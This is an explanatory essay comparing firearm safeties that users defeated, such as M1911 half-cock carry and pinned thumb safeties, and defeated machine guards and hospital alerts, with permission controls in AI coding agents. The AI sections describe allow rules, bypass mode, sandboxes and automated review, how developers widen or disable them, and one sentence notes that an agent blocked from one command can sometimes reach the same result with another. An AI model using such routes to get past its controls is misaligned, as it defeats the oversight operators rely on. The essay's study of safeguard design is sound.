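# Firearm safeties that users bypass, and what they predict about controls on AI systems

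## How a pistol safety and an AI permission work

A firearm safety is a mechanism that keeps a gun from firing unintentionally. Permission systems are a comparable mechanism in coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A permission system holds back an action until a stored rule, a person or a second AI model approves it. Both mechanisms can delay users at a bad moment, and users have found ways to bypass them.

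The M1911, the standard American service pistol of both world wars, has a safety lever placed for a right-handed thumb. Some left-handed soldiers reportedly carried the gun in a way that didn't require the lever. Does their behavior predict how operators will treat a poorly fitting control on an AI system?

An operator is the person or organisation that runs a deployed AI system and can set, answer or change its controls. In most of the evidence, the operator is a developer supervising a coding agent. Some AI companies use the word only for businesses that build products on their models, and would call this developer a user. A control is any mechanism meant to limit what a device or an AI system does, such as the pistol's lever or a message asking a developer to approve a command.

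### From trigger pull to shot

Pulling the trigger of an M1911 only releases the hammer, which the user or the previous shot has already cocked. The War Department's *Automatic Pistol, Caliber .45, M1911 and M1911A1* (1940), the Army's field manual for the weapon, describes the rest of the sequence.

To load, the soldier pushes a magazine into the grip, pulls the slide (the moving upper half of the pistol) fully back and lets it go. The backward stroke cocks the hammer and compresses the mainspring that will drive it. On its way forward, the slide strips a cartridge off the magazine and pushes it into the chamber. The sear, a small pivoting catch whose nose sits in a notch in the hammer, now keeps the hammer from falling. Squeezing the trigger moves the sear through a linking part called the disconnector. The nose comes out of the notch, and the hammer flies forward and hits the firing pin,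 which strikes the primer at the base of the cartridge. The burning powder drives the bullet forward and the slide back, and the slide throws out the empty case and cocks the hammer again. So once someone has loaded the chamber, the pistol stays cocked until someone deliberately lowers the hammer.

Each safety interrupts this sequence at a different point. The thumb safety, which the Army called the safety lock, is a lever at the left rear of the frame. Syd explains in *Is “Cocked and Locked” Dangerous?* that when the user pushes the lever up, part of it rotates and blocks the base of the sear, so the sear cannot release the hammer. This also locks the slide shut. Pushing the lever down frees both. The lever engages only when the hammer is fully cocked, as SIG Sauer tells buyers of its modern 1911. Using the thumb safety takes two separate acts, one to put it on and one, possibly in a hurry,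 to take it off.

The grip safety, a part in the back of the grip, locks the trigger until the user's hand presses the safety in. Anyone holding the pistol to fire it does this without having to think. The War Department called the grip safety an automatic device and put the disconnector in the same class, because it disconnects the trigger from the sear whenever the slide is not fully closed. A more general term is passive safety, which means a protection that works without any separate act by the user.

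The half-cock notch is harder to classify. It is a second cut in the hammer that meets the sear when the hammer is a few millimetres short of the firing pin. If the hammer slips from under someone's thumb, or the hook that holds it at full cock breaks, the sear drops into the notch and stops the hammer's fall. The Army had soldiers test this by drawing the hammer almost to full cock and letting it slip. They also squeezed the trigger with the sear in the notch to check that the hammer stayed in place. In this role the notch is a backup protection, which limits harm when the main protection has failed, and it works without anyone switching it on.

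But a user can also set the hammer in the notch on purpose, by drawing it back slightly with the thumb, and carry the loaded pistol that way, a practice called half-cock carry. The trigger then doesn't work, the thumb safety cannot engage, and the user has to pull the hammer all the way back with the thumb before firing. Sight M1911's *The Conditions of Readiness*, a page for owners of the pistol, advises against the practice but includes one man's account that his left-handed father used it in the Pacific. American Handgunner's *5-Point 1911 Safety Check* warns that dropping the gun can break the notch and let the gun fire.

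Army documents were inconsistent about whether the notch was a safety. The War Department's manual omits it from the description of the safety devices but has soldiers test it along with them. Sight M1911's *M1911 Manual*, a reproduction of an Army manual, includes a drill in which the recruit names the notch as one of four safety devices. *US Army Handguns*, a later manual, lists the "half-cock position" beside the thumb and grip safeties. Official wording therefore supported a soldier who took the notch for a safety, although the carries that the War Department prescribed in 1940 do not include it.

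The same manual describes the thumb lever as "within easy reach of the thumb". That is true of the right thumb. In the drill, the soldier draws with the right hand, works the magazine catch and slide stop with the right thumb, and uses the left hand for the slide and the magazines. When the pistol is in the left hand, the thumb lies along the other side of the frame, so the shooter has to shift grip or use the other hand to reach the lever. This is a misfit, a mismatch between a control and the body, task or setting of some of its users that makes it harder for them to use than for others. The grip safety and the hammer do not have this problem, because either hand squeezes the grip safety when holding the pistol, and the hammer sits in the middle.

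### Three ways to carry the pistol

Cocked and locked means a cartridge in the chamber, the hammer at full cock and the thumb safety up. The user pushes the safety lever down while raising the pistol, then squeezes the trigger. This takes one hand and one movement, if the thumb can reach the lever. The main sound before the shot is the lever's click. Fusion Firearms, which sells 1911 parts, describes the click as crisp in a well-fitted gun, but its sales page for new parts is poor evidence about a worn wartime pistol. The War Department prescribed carrying the pistol this way whenever it was likely to be used soon.

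With the hammer down on a loaded chamber, the user must first cock the hammer with the thumb. This can be done with one hand, but more slowly, and the sear clicks audibly as the hammer comes back. Lowering the hammer beforehand is the dangerous part, because the user has to hold it with a thumb, pull the trigger, and ease it down towards a live cartridge. If the thumb slips, the gun can fire. NPS History (2018) has a drill for an unloaded pistol in which the left hand presses the grip safety while the right lowers the hammer. The War Department noted that one hand was enough, because drawing the hammer slightly past full cock pushes the grip safety in. It still told soldiers not to lower the hammer on a live cartridge, since "the pistol is much safer cocked and locked".

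The last option is a full magazine, an empty chamber and the hammer down. Before the first shot, the user has to pull the slide back and release it, which is hard to do quietly. In the Army's drill, the left hand does this while the right holds the grip. Sight M1911 says some expert trainers can do it faster than most people manage a simple draw. It considers this an extra step and another chance for a mistake for everyone else, but gives no timings. The War Department prescribed the empty chamber for campaigns when soldiers did not expect to need the pistol soon. This carry doesn't use the thumb safety, so of the two the Army approved, it was the one a left-hander could use without struggling with the lever.

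### One action of a coding agent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that decides what to do next and writes it as a request, and an ordinary program around the model, called the harness, that carries out the request and returns the result. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. The harness also checks permissions. Telling the model to leave a folder alone changes what the model attempts but not what the harness allows, as Anthropic warns users of its coding agent Claude Code.

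When Claude Code proposes to run a project's tests with `npm test`, the harness first compares the command with its stored rules. It checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, however broad or narrow that rule is. A deny rule blocks the command. An ask rule makes the harness ask the developer whether to run it. An allow rule lets a class of actions run without a question, and its breadth depends on where its author puts the wildcard. For example, `git log *` covers commands that show a project's history, while `git *` covers every command in the version-control program git.

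If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's mode. In manual mode, the developer gets a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. For the tests, the prompt shows the command with a short description and offers up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands; yes, and switch to automated review; no. A plain yes allows only this run. The second answer also saves an allow rule, so later `npm test` commands normally run without a prompt in every session in that code repository.

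In automated review, a second AI model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions covered by an allow rule and edits to files inside the project go ahead without review. The second model reviews the rest, including most shell commands, and would review the test run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program, while automated review is on, because they would let commands skip the review entirely. Anthropic began making automated review the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and its *Permission modes* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A developer who wants manual prompts generally has to choose them.

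Bypass mode turns off all permission prompts, so the tests run without approval. Deny rules still block any action they match. Anthropic recommends the mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, where the agent cannot do damage.

Rules and prompts determine whether a command may start, while a sandbox limits which files and networks it can reach once it is running. The operating system enforces those limits on the command and on any program it launches. The tests might be allowed to start and then fail because they need a file outside the sandbox. In Claude Code the sandbox is optional, and when a developer turns it on, most commands inside it run without a prompt because the sandbox already limits what they can reach.

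OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two layers of control: a sandbox that limits what it can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask for approval. Under one common policy, OpenAI says, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. The request goes to the developer by default, or to a reviewing model if the developer prefers. According to OpenAI, that model does not review routine actions the sandbox already permits. Codex also has a "full access" setting, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

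Zhong and colleagues found no common practice for sandboxing among six coding agents. Codex and Cursor turn a sandbox on by default and offer to rerun a failed command outside it; Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot let the user decide whether to turn one on; OpenCode has none. Zhong and colleagues use the term "sandbox misfit" for a sandbox that stops legitimate work, such as test suites or project builds, while leaving the files inside it exposed. The problem of blocked work is similar to the left-hander's complaint. A developer whose project keeps everything in one folder may barely notice the sandbox, while one whose build needs outside files runs into it repeatedly.

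A workaround gets the work done while making a control ineffective, whether by disabling it, widening it, avoiding it or answering it without attention. Half-cock carry avoids the thumb safety. On a coding agent, bypass mode disables the permission prompts, an allow rule for every shell command widens the permission until none of them needs approval, and a user who says yes by reflex answers the prompt without judging the request. An agent that may not use one command can sometimes get the same result with another. However, the setting alone does not show whether someone is working around a control. An allow rule for only `npm test` uses the permission system as its designers intended, and so does bypass mode in a throwaway container.

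### Who can change the settings

In Claude Code, the answer depends on whether the setting is personal, shared by a project's team along with its code, or a managed setting that an organisation imposes on its members.

| Control | Effect on the test command | Who can change it | What an organisation can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | Runs it without a question | The developer, by hand or from a prompt; the project's team, in a shared file | Its own rules as the only ones that count |
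| Permission prompt | Holds it until a person answers | The developer, by switching mode | A prompt for commands it chooses |
| Automated review | Holds it until a second model decides | The developer, by switching mode | Review as the default, or no automated review |
| Sandbox | Runs it with limited reach | The developer, in the settings | Its own sandbox settings |
| Bypass mode | Runs it at once | The developer, at launch or in personal settings | A ban on the mode |

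An organisation's managed settings override nearly everything else, including options that the developer types at launch. A deny rule applies whichever level sets it, so a developer can add to the organisation's prohibitions but cannot remove them. Anthropic gives shared project files less power. They cannot start a session in bypass mode or in automated review, and their allow rules take effect only after the developer has accepted the folder as trustworthy. These limits prevent a stranger from publishing code that grants itself permissions.

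OpenAI similarly lets organisations override developers' settings in Codex. Developers can write their own policy for the reviewing model, but the organisation's requirements take precedence, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes an example that rules out full access by permitting only two sandbox modes, one for reading and one for writing within the workspace. On a machine that no organisation manages, the developer who answers the approval prompts can also turn them off.

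## The half-cock carry and other firearm safeties that users defeated

The story that left-handed American soldiers carried the M1911 at half-cock seems to come from one account. Sight M1911 prints it under the name of Dale Ireland, whose left-handed father carried the pistol through the Pacific war. He told his son that he regularly kept the hammer at half-cock, especially at night and on patrol.

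The account is fairly good evidence of what this one man did. It is secondhand and dates from long after the war, but it is specific, down to the pistol being an M1911 rather than the later M1911A1. Ireland also says he imagines the position is unsafe, so he isn't recommending it.

Ireland also makes the much broader claim that half-cock was a common carry in that war, "especially by left-handers". He doesn't make clear whether this came from his father or is his own impression. He gives no number and names no other soldier who did it.

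No Army record appears to back him up. The manuals prescribe how soldiers should carry the pistol and don't report how they did. The nearest thing to independent testimony is in *A Couple of Old School 1911 Questions*, a thread on a Smith & Wesson owners' forum in which Dump1567 asks how left-handers carried the gun before two-sided safety levers became popular. One participant remembers that "every once in a while" he would meet an old-timer who kept his pistol at half-cock, and that some of them refused to change. He doesn't say that these men were left-handed or had been soldiers. The left-handed old-timers he mentions kept the hammer all the way down instead.

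Any estimate of how common half-cock carry was would have to start from the number of soldiers who carried a pistol, which is itself uncertain. American Rifleman's *The G.I. .45 M1911 In World War II* quotes a wartime report that the gun "held up very well, but used very little", and adds that many troops obtained one without authorisation. About one person in ten is left-handed, according to American Handgunner, but another participant in the forum thread recalls that the Army made its men shoot right-handed. If Shooting Illustrated's *Tech Wisdom* (2025) is right that soldiers usually carried the later M1911A1 with an empty chamber, most of them had no use for the thumb safety. Half-cock carry may therefore have been rare in the Army even if it was common among the men Ireland's father knew.

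### Noise and the left hand

Ireland's father said the half-cock carry was "all about noise reduction for lefties", because bringing the hammer from half-cock to full cock was much quieter. Ireland doesn't say what it was quieter than, but the most likely comparison is working the slide to load an empty chamber. His father also said that, being left-handed, he couldn't use the thumb safety "effectively", which is the only reason given in the short version of the story.

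Each of the two reasons counted against one of the Army's two approved carries. On a night patrol the 1940 rule meant carrying the gun cocked and locked, which a right-handed soldier could manage quietly but a left-hander found harder because of the safety lever. A left-hander could avoid the lever by keeping the chamber empty, but then he had to work the slide within earshot of the enemy. If he had faced only one of these problems, he would still have had an approved way to carry the gun.

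He kept the chamber loaded, as the rule required, but gave up the thumb safety. He probably also went against the warning in the War Department's firing-range rules about lowering the hammer on a live cartridge. Shooting Illustrated's *Is the Half-Cock a Good Safety Feature?* (2017) notes that putting a loaded M1911 at half-cock involves the same risky step.

The account doesn't explain why he didn't carry the gun with the hammer all the way down on the loaded chamber, which also avoids both the lever and the slide. He may have believed half-cock gave some protection. Ireland writes of "a small amount of safety that could quickly be released". He may also have known the position from lever-action rifles. Many have a half-cock notch, which for years people considered an adequate safety for carrying a loaded rifle, according to Shooting Illustrated. A recruit who had grown up hunting with one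 might have treated the pistol the same way.

A reader of Forgotten Weapons, a site about firearms history, describes a father who was a machine gunner in Europe and carried his M1911 with the hammer down on a loaded chamber, against regulations. A machine gunner might not have both hands free to work the slide, and he thought he could cock the hammer fast enough with one thumb. He also thought nobody would bother him about it, because a lowered hammer attracts less attention than a cocked one.

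The Army had not always favored the carry that Ireland's father rejected. *Introducing The M1911 To Service* (American Rifleman, 2022) reports that the Army's 1912 description of the pistol told soldiers not to holster it cocked and locked "except in an emergency". The article objects that nobody can know in advance when an emergency will happen. By 1940 the Army had relaxed the condition to probable early use, but a soldier who distrusted a cocked pistol in his holster could still cite the older official text.

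### What other left-handers did

Participants in Dump1567's thread describe several ways for left-handers to work the M1911's lever. Some pushed it down with the index finger while drawing. Others reached the left thumb over the back of the frame, then moved it back to the right side before firing. Others held the gun in both hands and used the right thumb. One participant says such methods seem slow but get quick with practice. Another recalls that Jeff Cooper, the former Marine officer who did the most to make cocked and locked the standard carry, demonstrated the index-finger method and described it as "perhaps not as fast, but just as well".

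Some left-handers didn't use the thumb safety. They carried the pistol cocked and relied on the grip safety alone, or they kept the hammer down. One Navy man who had trouble qualifying left-handed switched hands during training in 1969, after a Marine instructor noticed that his right eye was dominant. He qualified as an expert and has carried guns right-handed ever since.

The poor fit made the lever slower to operate and harder to learn for left-handers, but they could still use it. They dealt with this in different ways, and nobody knows how many chose each way. Most of these recollections seem to concern police officers and private owners after the war, who could practise for years, whereas a wartime draftee probably had much less time.

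### Why the notch was a poor substitute

A half-cock position can be a proper safety if the designer intends it as one. According to a reader of Forgotten Weapons, the half-cock on the Soviet TT-33 pistol is the intended safety and also locks the slide. A soldier who carried the M1911 at half-cock, however, was using a backup protection as his main safety.

If a blow breaks the notch, the grip safety doesn't help, because the hammer can then fall without anyone pulling the trigger. In Dump1567's thread, a participant says a boss dropped his Combat Commander, a shortened M1911, onto the floor of his light aircraft, and it fired and put a hole in the instrument panel. The participant implies that the gun was at half-cock, since the boss accepted his colleagues' advice to stop carrying it that way only after the accident.

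A user easing the hammer forward may also miss the half-cock notch. If he lets go of the trigger at the wrong moment, the sear can end up on the front edge of the notch instead of inside it. Shooting Illustrated warned in 2025 that the hammer then looks properly set but isn't locked, so a knock or a pull of the trigger can drop it. The War Department told soldiers to test their safeties often, because one that doesn't work when expected is "a dangerous device". Its test of the notch could reveal a worn part, but it couldn't show whether a soldier had set the hammer correctly each time he used the notch.

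A hammer falling from half-cock can fire the gun, though sources disagree about how often. The 2025 column says the blow is "occasionally" enough, depending on the firing pin's weight, the strength of its spring and the hardness of the primer. In Shooting Illustrated's 2017 column, a writer who had worked as an expert witness in lawsuits over such accidents reports that standard M1911s fired in more than half of his test attempts. He doesn't give the number of attempts, pistols or types of ammunition, so his figure shouldn't be applied to wartime guns.

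Later pistols are less suited to half-cock carry. If the pistol has a "Series 80" hammer, pulling the trigger drops the hammer from half-cock. According to Sight M1911, modern Colts and guns from Springfield Armory have these hammers. A participant in the forum thread says the change made half-cock a better backup, because the shelf on newer pistols catches a slipping hammer closer to the frame, so the hammer has less energy if the shelf fails. If he is right, the makers improved the part for its intended job but removed the feature that half-cock carriers relied on, a trigger that did nothing. The change didn't affect Ireland's father, whose pistol was decades older, but it would affect anyone who copied him with a modern gun.

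### Safeties that other users disabled

The best-documented case is the Shanghai Municipal Police, which W. E. Fairbairn and E. A. Sykes trained between the world wars. They described their methods in *Shooting to Live* (1942). Most of the gunfights they trained officers for took place at four yards or less, often in the dark, and an officer who needed much longer than a third of a second for his first shot was likely to lose. They had the thumb safeties of the force's Colt pistols permanently fixed in the firing position. *Shooting To Live* (2010), a blog post about the book, quotes their reason: "the fumbling and uncertainty inherent in the use of the safety-catch". Firearms News says that officers had been forgetting to take the safety off during gunfights.

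Fairbairn (1927) had already said much the same in *Handgunning in the 1920s*, an American Rifleman article that the magazine has since republished. He reports that the safeties on "our own private guns" no longer functioned. His argument was partly about speed, but he also thought that safeties made people careless, and pointed out that nobody would hand a friend a loaded shotgun barrel first just because the safety was on.

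Instead of relying on the safety lever, the Shanghai police carried the pistol with a full magazine and an empty chamber, and loaded it as they drew. Fairbairn claimed that he and his colleagues could draw, load, fire and hit a target in about a second. An empty chamber protects against a dropped gun and a careless finger at least as well as the lever does. Officers forgot to move the lever, so the force drilled them in loading the pistol, although that took a larger movement.

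Forgotten Weapons' *Shanghai Municipal Police Colt 1908 at RIA* shows one of the force's smaller pistols, which survives with its safety immobilised under the policy. A reader comments that immobilising the safety also stopped its lever from holding the slide open.

Later shooters moved away from the Shanghai method. KR Training, a firearms school, writes that starting with a loaded chamber and taking the safety off during the draw proved faster, and that larger, easier levers were "definitely a factor" in the change. This is one instructor's history, not a measurement, but it suggests that part of Fairbairn and Sykes's complaint was about the small safety lever on the pistols of their day.

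A passive safety can also fit some users badly. Some hands don't press a grip safety in far enough, and then the trigger won't move. Shooting Illustrated's *Pinned 1911 Grip Safety* (2019) attributes the disabled grip safety on a reader's old target pistol to a previous owner whose hand probably did not fit the gun. The poor fit would have reduced his accuracy and perhaps lost him whole shots in timed events. One Forgotten Weapons reader, who said his hands were neither small nor weak, failed to press his grip safety in "numerous times" while practising at home without ammunition. He blamed a stiff spring and the way the wide grip met his palm.

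The thumb safety contributed to the problem. Handguns magazine recommends resting the thumb on top of the lever, partly because shooters otherwise sometimes knock the safety on while firing. But this hold tends to lift the palm away from the grip safety, making that safety less dependable.

Cooper taught that hold, and reportedly disabled the grip safeties on his own pistols. The evidence is secondhand, from a reader's comment at Forgotten Weapons and a John1911 article about people who disable theirs because Cooper did. The article advises them to fix the part or buy a pistol without a grip safety. It argues that Cooper did the best he could with the technology of his time, and manufacturers have since sold grip safeties with a bump that the palm presses more reliably. So some people still copy Cooper even though the grip safeties on their own pistols fit the hold.

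Owners of the Browning Hi-Power, a 1935 pistol, have a reputation for removing its magazine disconnect, which prevents firing while the magazine is out. They usually complain that it worsens the trigger pull and keeps an empty magazine from dropping freely. This account rests more on common knowledge among shooters than on documentation, and has no figures to support it.

Single-action revolvers, which the user cocks by thumb before each shot, are the closest parallel to half-cock carry. Many have a notch that holds the hammer slightly back, and some users relied on it so they could load all six chambers. Shooting Illustrated says the notch was not considered safe for carrying and that users customarily left the chamber under the hammer empty. This was safer but left them five shots instead of six, so people had a reason to ignore the custom.

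### Missing counts

All these cases survive because somebody found them worth telling. People wrote about the pistol that shot an instrument panel and the famous instructor who disabled a safety, but nobody wrote about a soldier who used the safety lever for three years as the manual told him to. Even if ninety-nine users in a hundred had complied, the record could look much the same.

The cases are not independent of each other either, because people copied Cooper and two instructors decided for the whole Shanghai force. The Shanghai decision is the only one here with something like a known denominator, since the policy covered the force's Colt pistols, but it doesn't show what the officers would have chosen for themselves.

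It is just as hard to say whether disabling a safety led to more accidents. One Forgotten Weapons reader wants to compare accidental discharges among pistols with no manual safety, a grip safety, a thumb safety, or both. He also asks who has ever lost a gunfight by not squeezing the grip hard enough. Nobody in the discussion answers with data. Without that comparison, both those who disabled safeties and those who warned against it were arguing from memorable incidents.

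The cases do establish that some trained and experienced people defeated safeties, and what reasons they or others gave. Apart from Fairbairn's worry about carelessness, nearly all of those reasons concern the safety getting in the way of a shot the user wanted to take.

### Safeties that users mostly left alone

Several common safeties rarely appear in accounts of users defeating a safety. A firing-pin block keeps the firing pin from moving until the user pulls the trigger. A transfer bar, found in many modern revolvers, rises between the hammer and the firing pin only during a trigger pull, so a blow to the hammer at any other time can't reach the cartridge. A trigger safety, best known from Glock pistols, is a small lever in the face of the trigger that keeps the trigger from moving unless a finger presses both. All three are passive and switch off during the trigger pull that fires the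 gun.

Shooting Illustrated notes that mechanisms blocking the hammer or firing pin have reduced the need to keep an empty chamber under a revolver's hammer. They also addressed the reason owners trusted the half-cock notch, because owners can load the sixth chamber without having to remember anything new.

But the evidence that users accept these parts is mainly the absence of complaints, and there is evidence that they don't accept firing-pin blocks. Moats, in *History, Caution and Advice to Those New to the 1911*, says that nearly every maker of expensive M1911s leaves the block out. It adds parts between the trigger and the shot, so more can go wrong, though he says that a gun with one can still have a superb trigger. Buyers who dislike the block can buy a pistol without it instead of disabling it, so a count of altered guns would miss them.

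The grip safety is also passive, but people disabled it anyway, seemingly because they noticed it more often than a transfer bar. A grip safety that doesn't fit the hand sometimes blocks a shot the shooter intends, while a working transfer bar almost never does. Unobtrusive safeties also have limits. A trigger safety guards against some accidental trigger movements but not against a careless finger, and one Forgotten Weapons reader complains that people always blame Glock accidents on poor training. Another says the grip safety switches off as soon as someone takes hold of the gun, and he thinks most accidents happen during handling.

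### Levers on both sides

The thumb safety that gave left-handers so much trouble was a late request from the Army. John Browning, the pistol's designer, added it shortly before production began, according to American Rifleman. Forgotten Weapons' *Safeties* describes the Army's record of why it chose its safety requirements as "a bit hazy", so it is hard to say whether anyone considered left-handed soldiers.

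Gunsmiths could fit a safety lever on each side of the frame early on. Dump1567's thread mentions two well-known Texas lawmen, M. T. Gonzaullas and Homer Garrison, who wore an M1911 on each hip, with custom two-sided safeties. Such levers reached ordinary owners much later. The left-handed man who reached over the frame with his thumb had already learned to do so when two-sided levers first came on the market, and his partner helped him fit one.

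The Beretta 92F, which replaced the M1911 in 1985 according to Sight M1911, has safety levers on both sides of its slide. It appears to be the first general-issue American service pistol with them, though another country's may have had them earlier. A retired Navy man complains at Forgotten Weapons that the lever sits on the slide and moves in the wrong direction, and that the services required people to use it even though the pistol's heavy first trigger pull was supposed to make a manual safety unnecessary.

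No one seems to have measured whether two-sided levers made left-handers more likely to use the safety. The forum thread contains one left-hander's preference: the M1911 is the only gun on which he insists on a left-handed lever. He has learned to work around most right-handed firearms, and he shoots bolt-action rifles as fast as any right-hander.

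## What makes people bypass a safeguard

The firearm record includes particular people's reasons for bypassing a safety, but not how many people did so. Researchers have studied both questions for factory machine guards and hospital medication checks. Their evidence is better than anecdote, although the best-known figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Defeated guards on German machines

Many factory machines have a guard door with an interlock, a switch that stops dangerous movement when someone opens the door. Some interlocks are easy to defeat. If a metal tongue on the door operates the switch, a worker can unscrew the tongue, leave it plugged into the switch and run the machine with the door open.

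People often say that workers have defeated about 37% of machine guards. The figure comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study of metalworking firms for Germany's statutory accident insurers. The insurers' umbrella body, now called DGUV, later wrote in *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* that the study had proved workers defeated over a third of guards.

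The researchers used a short questionnaire, filled in by 940 people, instead of counting guards, because they thought it would cost too much to inspect all of the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms the insurers covered. It asked what percentage of guards were, "in your opinion", permanently defeated, and what percentage temporarily. The average for both together was just under 37%. About two thirds of the respondents were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were people from operations or management who were on a training course. The company specialists, who probably knew the machines best, gave a significantly lower estimate of just under a third.

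A second questionnaire covered 202 actual machines. Inspectors filled it in on routine visits whenever they found a defeated guard or the staff pointed one out, ideally with the person who worked at the machine. This sample can't show how common defeating is, because it includes only machines with defeated guards. It probably also has too many defeats that are easy to see and too few that are hidden in software. But it is much better evidence about motives, because the inspectors could ask workers about a particular machine while standing next to it.

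About a quarter of the workers said that defeating the guard made the work faster or raised output, and a similar share said it let them see what the machine was doing. About 9% said they couldn't do the job otherwise. Their explanation is plausible, because where workers had defeated a guard for automatic running or for setting up the machine, roughly 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the task with the guard working. On those machines the guard didn't suit the task, which would have been a problem for anyone who had to do it.

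Defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average. In about three quarters of cases the worker didn't have to make or buy anything, and workers could quickly undo more than 90% of the defeats. But when they had defeated a guard for a special task, they left it defeated during normal automatic operation in 69% of cases.

The workers also thought the practice fairly safe. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while the inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Only 3% of workers regarded defeating a guard as a sporting challenge, so bravado explains little. Apfeld and colleagues think the workers drew the wrong conclusion from uneventful days, going from "nothing has happened a thousand times" to "nothing ever happens". This assumes that the inspectors were right about the danger. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202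 machines, but the researchers could not attribute all of these to the defeated guards, and they had no machines with intact guards for comparison.

Other people also encouraged workers to bypass safeguards. In nearly 60% of cases the company tolerated it, 14% of workers said somebody expected it of them, and 10% reported strong pressure from colleagues. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown workers how to do it.

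DGUV ran a shorter online survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that workers defeat guards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the new survey asked about machines instead of guards and covered all industries. More than half of the respondents thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade, but this is an opinion, as are their estimates.

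In the new survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers often or constantly defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and only 14.9% for devices that don't put a barrier in the way, such as light curtains, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV attributes the lower figure to workers usually finding such devices less disruptive. The devices may also be harder to defeat, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

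Defeated guards also appear to be more common where supervisors know of them. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected in firms where a supervisor had known of a defeated guard, compared with 22.9% in firms where none had. For permanent defeats, the estimates were 10.9% and 5.7%. Lax supervision may lead workers to defeat more guards, but supervisors in workshops full of badly designed machines also have more defeated guards to overlook.

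### Barcodes and drug alerts

In hospitals with barcode systems, a nurse scans the medicine and then the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct. In 2008 Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround to these systems and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on the computer cart. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them together.

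If a copy of a patient's barcode is kept on the cart, a nurse can scan it successfully every time without going near the patient. The computer's record then appears to show full compliance, although the scans no longer confirm that the right person is getting the drug. By contrast, anyone who inspects a pistol can see that its safety has been pinned.

The list of 15 types of workaround and 31 causes doesn't show how often nurses used any of the workarounds. The causes still matter, because many probably had nothing to do with laziness. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, lists drugs and wristbands without a working barcode, poor network connections, and software too inflexible for the way a ward works. A nurse who can't scan a patient's wristband has to find another way to give the medicine.

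Drug alerts are closer to permission prompts. When a doctor orders a drug that might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the prescribing software shows a warning, which the doctor can usually override and often does. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates can exceed 90%.

The usual explanation for overridden alerts is alert fatigue, the medical counterpart of approval fatigue. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies of clinicians' responses to interaction alerts, write that poor acceptance is often linked to it. However, Ray and Wilson (2026) examined how earlier reviews measured alert fatigue and consider its criteria poorly defined. A high override rate doesn't establish that doctors have alert fatigue, because they may be right to override the alerts.

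People who bypass a safeguard are sometimes right to do so. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed the medical records behind 382 drug alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't apply to drug alerts in general. But a doctor who read these alerts and dismissed nearly all of them would have shown good judgment.

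After enough false alarms, a doctor may stop reading alerts and override them out of habit, including the rare one that could have prevented harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues, who found that the more alerts clinicians got per patient encounter, the less attention they gave each one.

At one hospital, more forceful alerts stopped a much larger share of the prescriptions they flagged. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.91%, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99% (517 of more than 52,000). The force of the alert may not explain all of the difference, because the hospital used the levels for different kinds of problem, and doctors had better reasons to heed an alert about a serious one.

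### The compliance budget

Computer security has a similar problem with employees who ignore the rules. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees personally experienced or expected. A benefit to the company therefore had little influence unless the employee shared in it.

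The "budget" in the title is a limit on how much of this burden an employee will put up with. Beyond that limit, compliance declines. An organisation can influence the limit but cannot remove it, so it should ask for compliance where it matters most. If this is right, a pointless rule does harm even when everyone obeys it, because it uses up willingness that may be needed for a more important rule later.

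The idea is plausible, and unlike the machine studies, it explains how an employee may reject a reasonable control because of all the others that came before it. But 17 interviews can't establish how large the budget is or whether different kinds of effort draw on the same one. The idea also may not apply to the M1911, because a soldier who found the thumb safety awkward had no long list of other pistol safeties to wear out his patience.

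Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) observe in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* that many organisations still manage security by forbidding things and punishing people who do them anyway.

### Rating the incentive to defeat a guard

ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, includes a procedure machine designers can use to predict which guards workers will want to defeat. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024).

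ISO defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action" that disables or bypasses an interlock, so that someone uses the machine in a way the designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. The action must be possible by hand or with readily available objects, such as coins, adhesive tape, string and screwdrivers, so designers should expect it.

The rating method comes from DGUV's research institute. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web tool that applies the method, the incentive to defeat a device depends on how much doing so would benefit the work. A guard that hinders a task or makes it impossible creates an incentive. People familiar with running the machine should do the rating, which they can do while the machine is being designed, before delivery or once it is in use.

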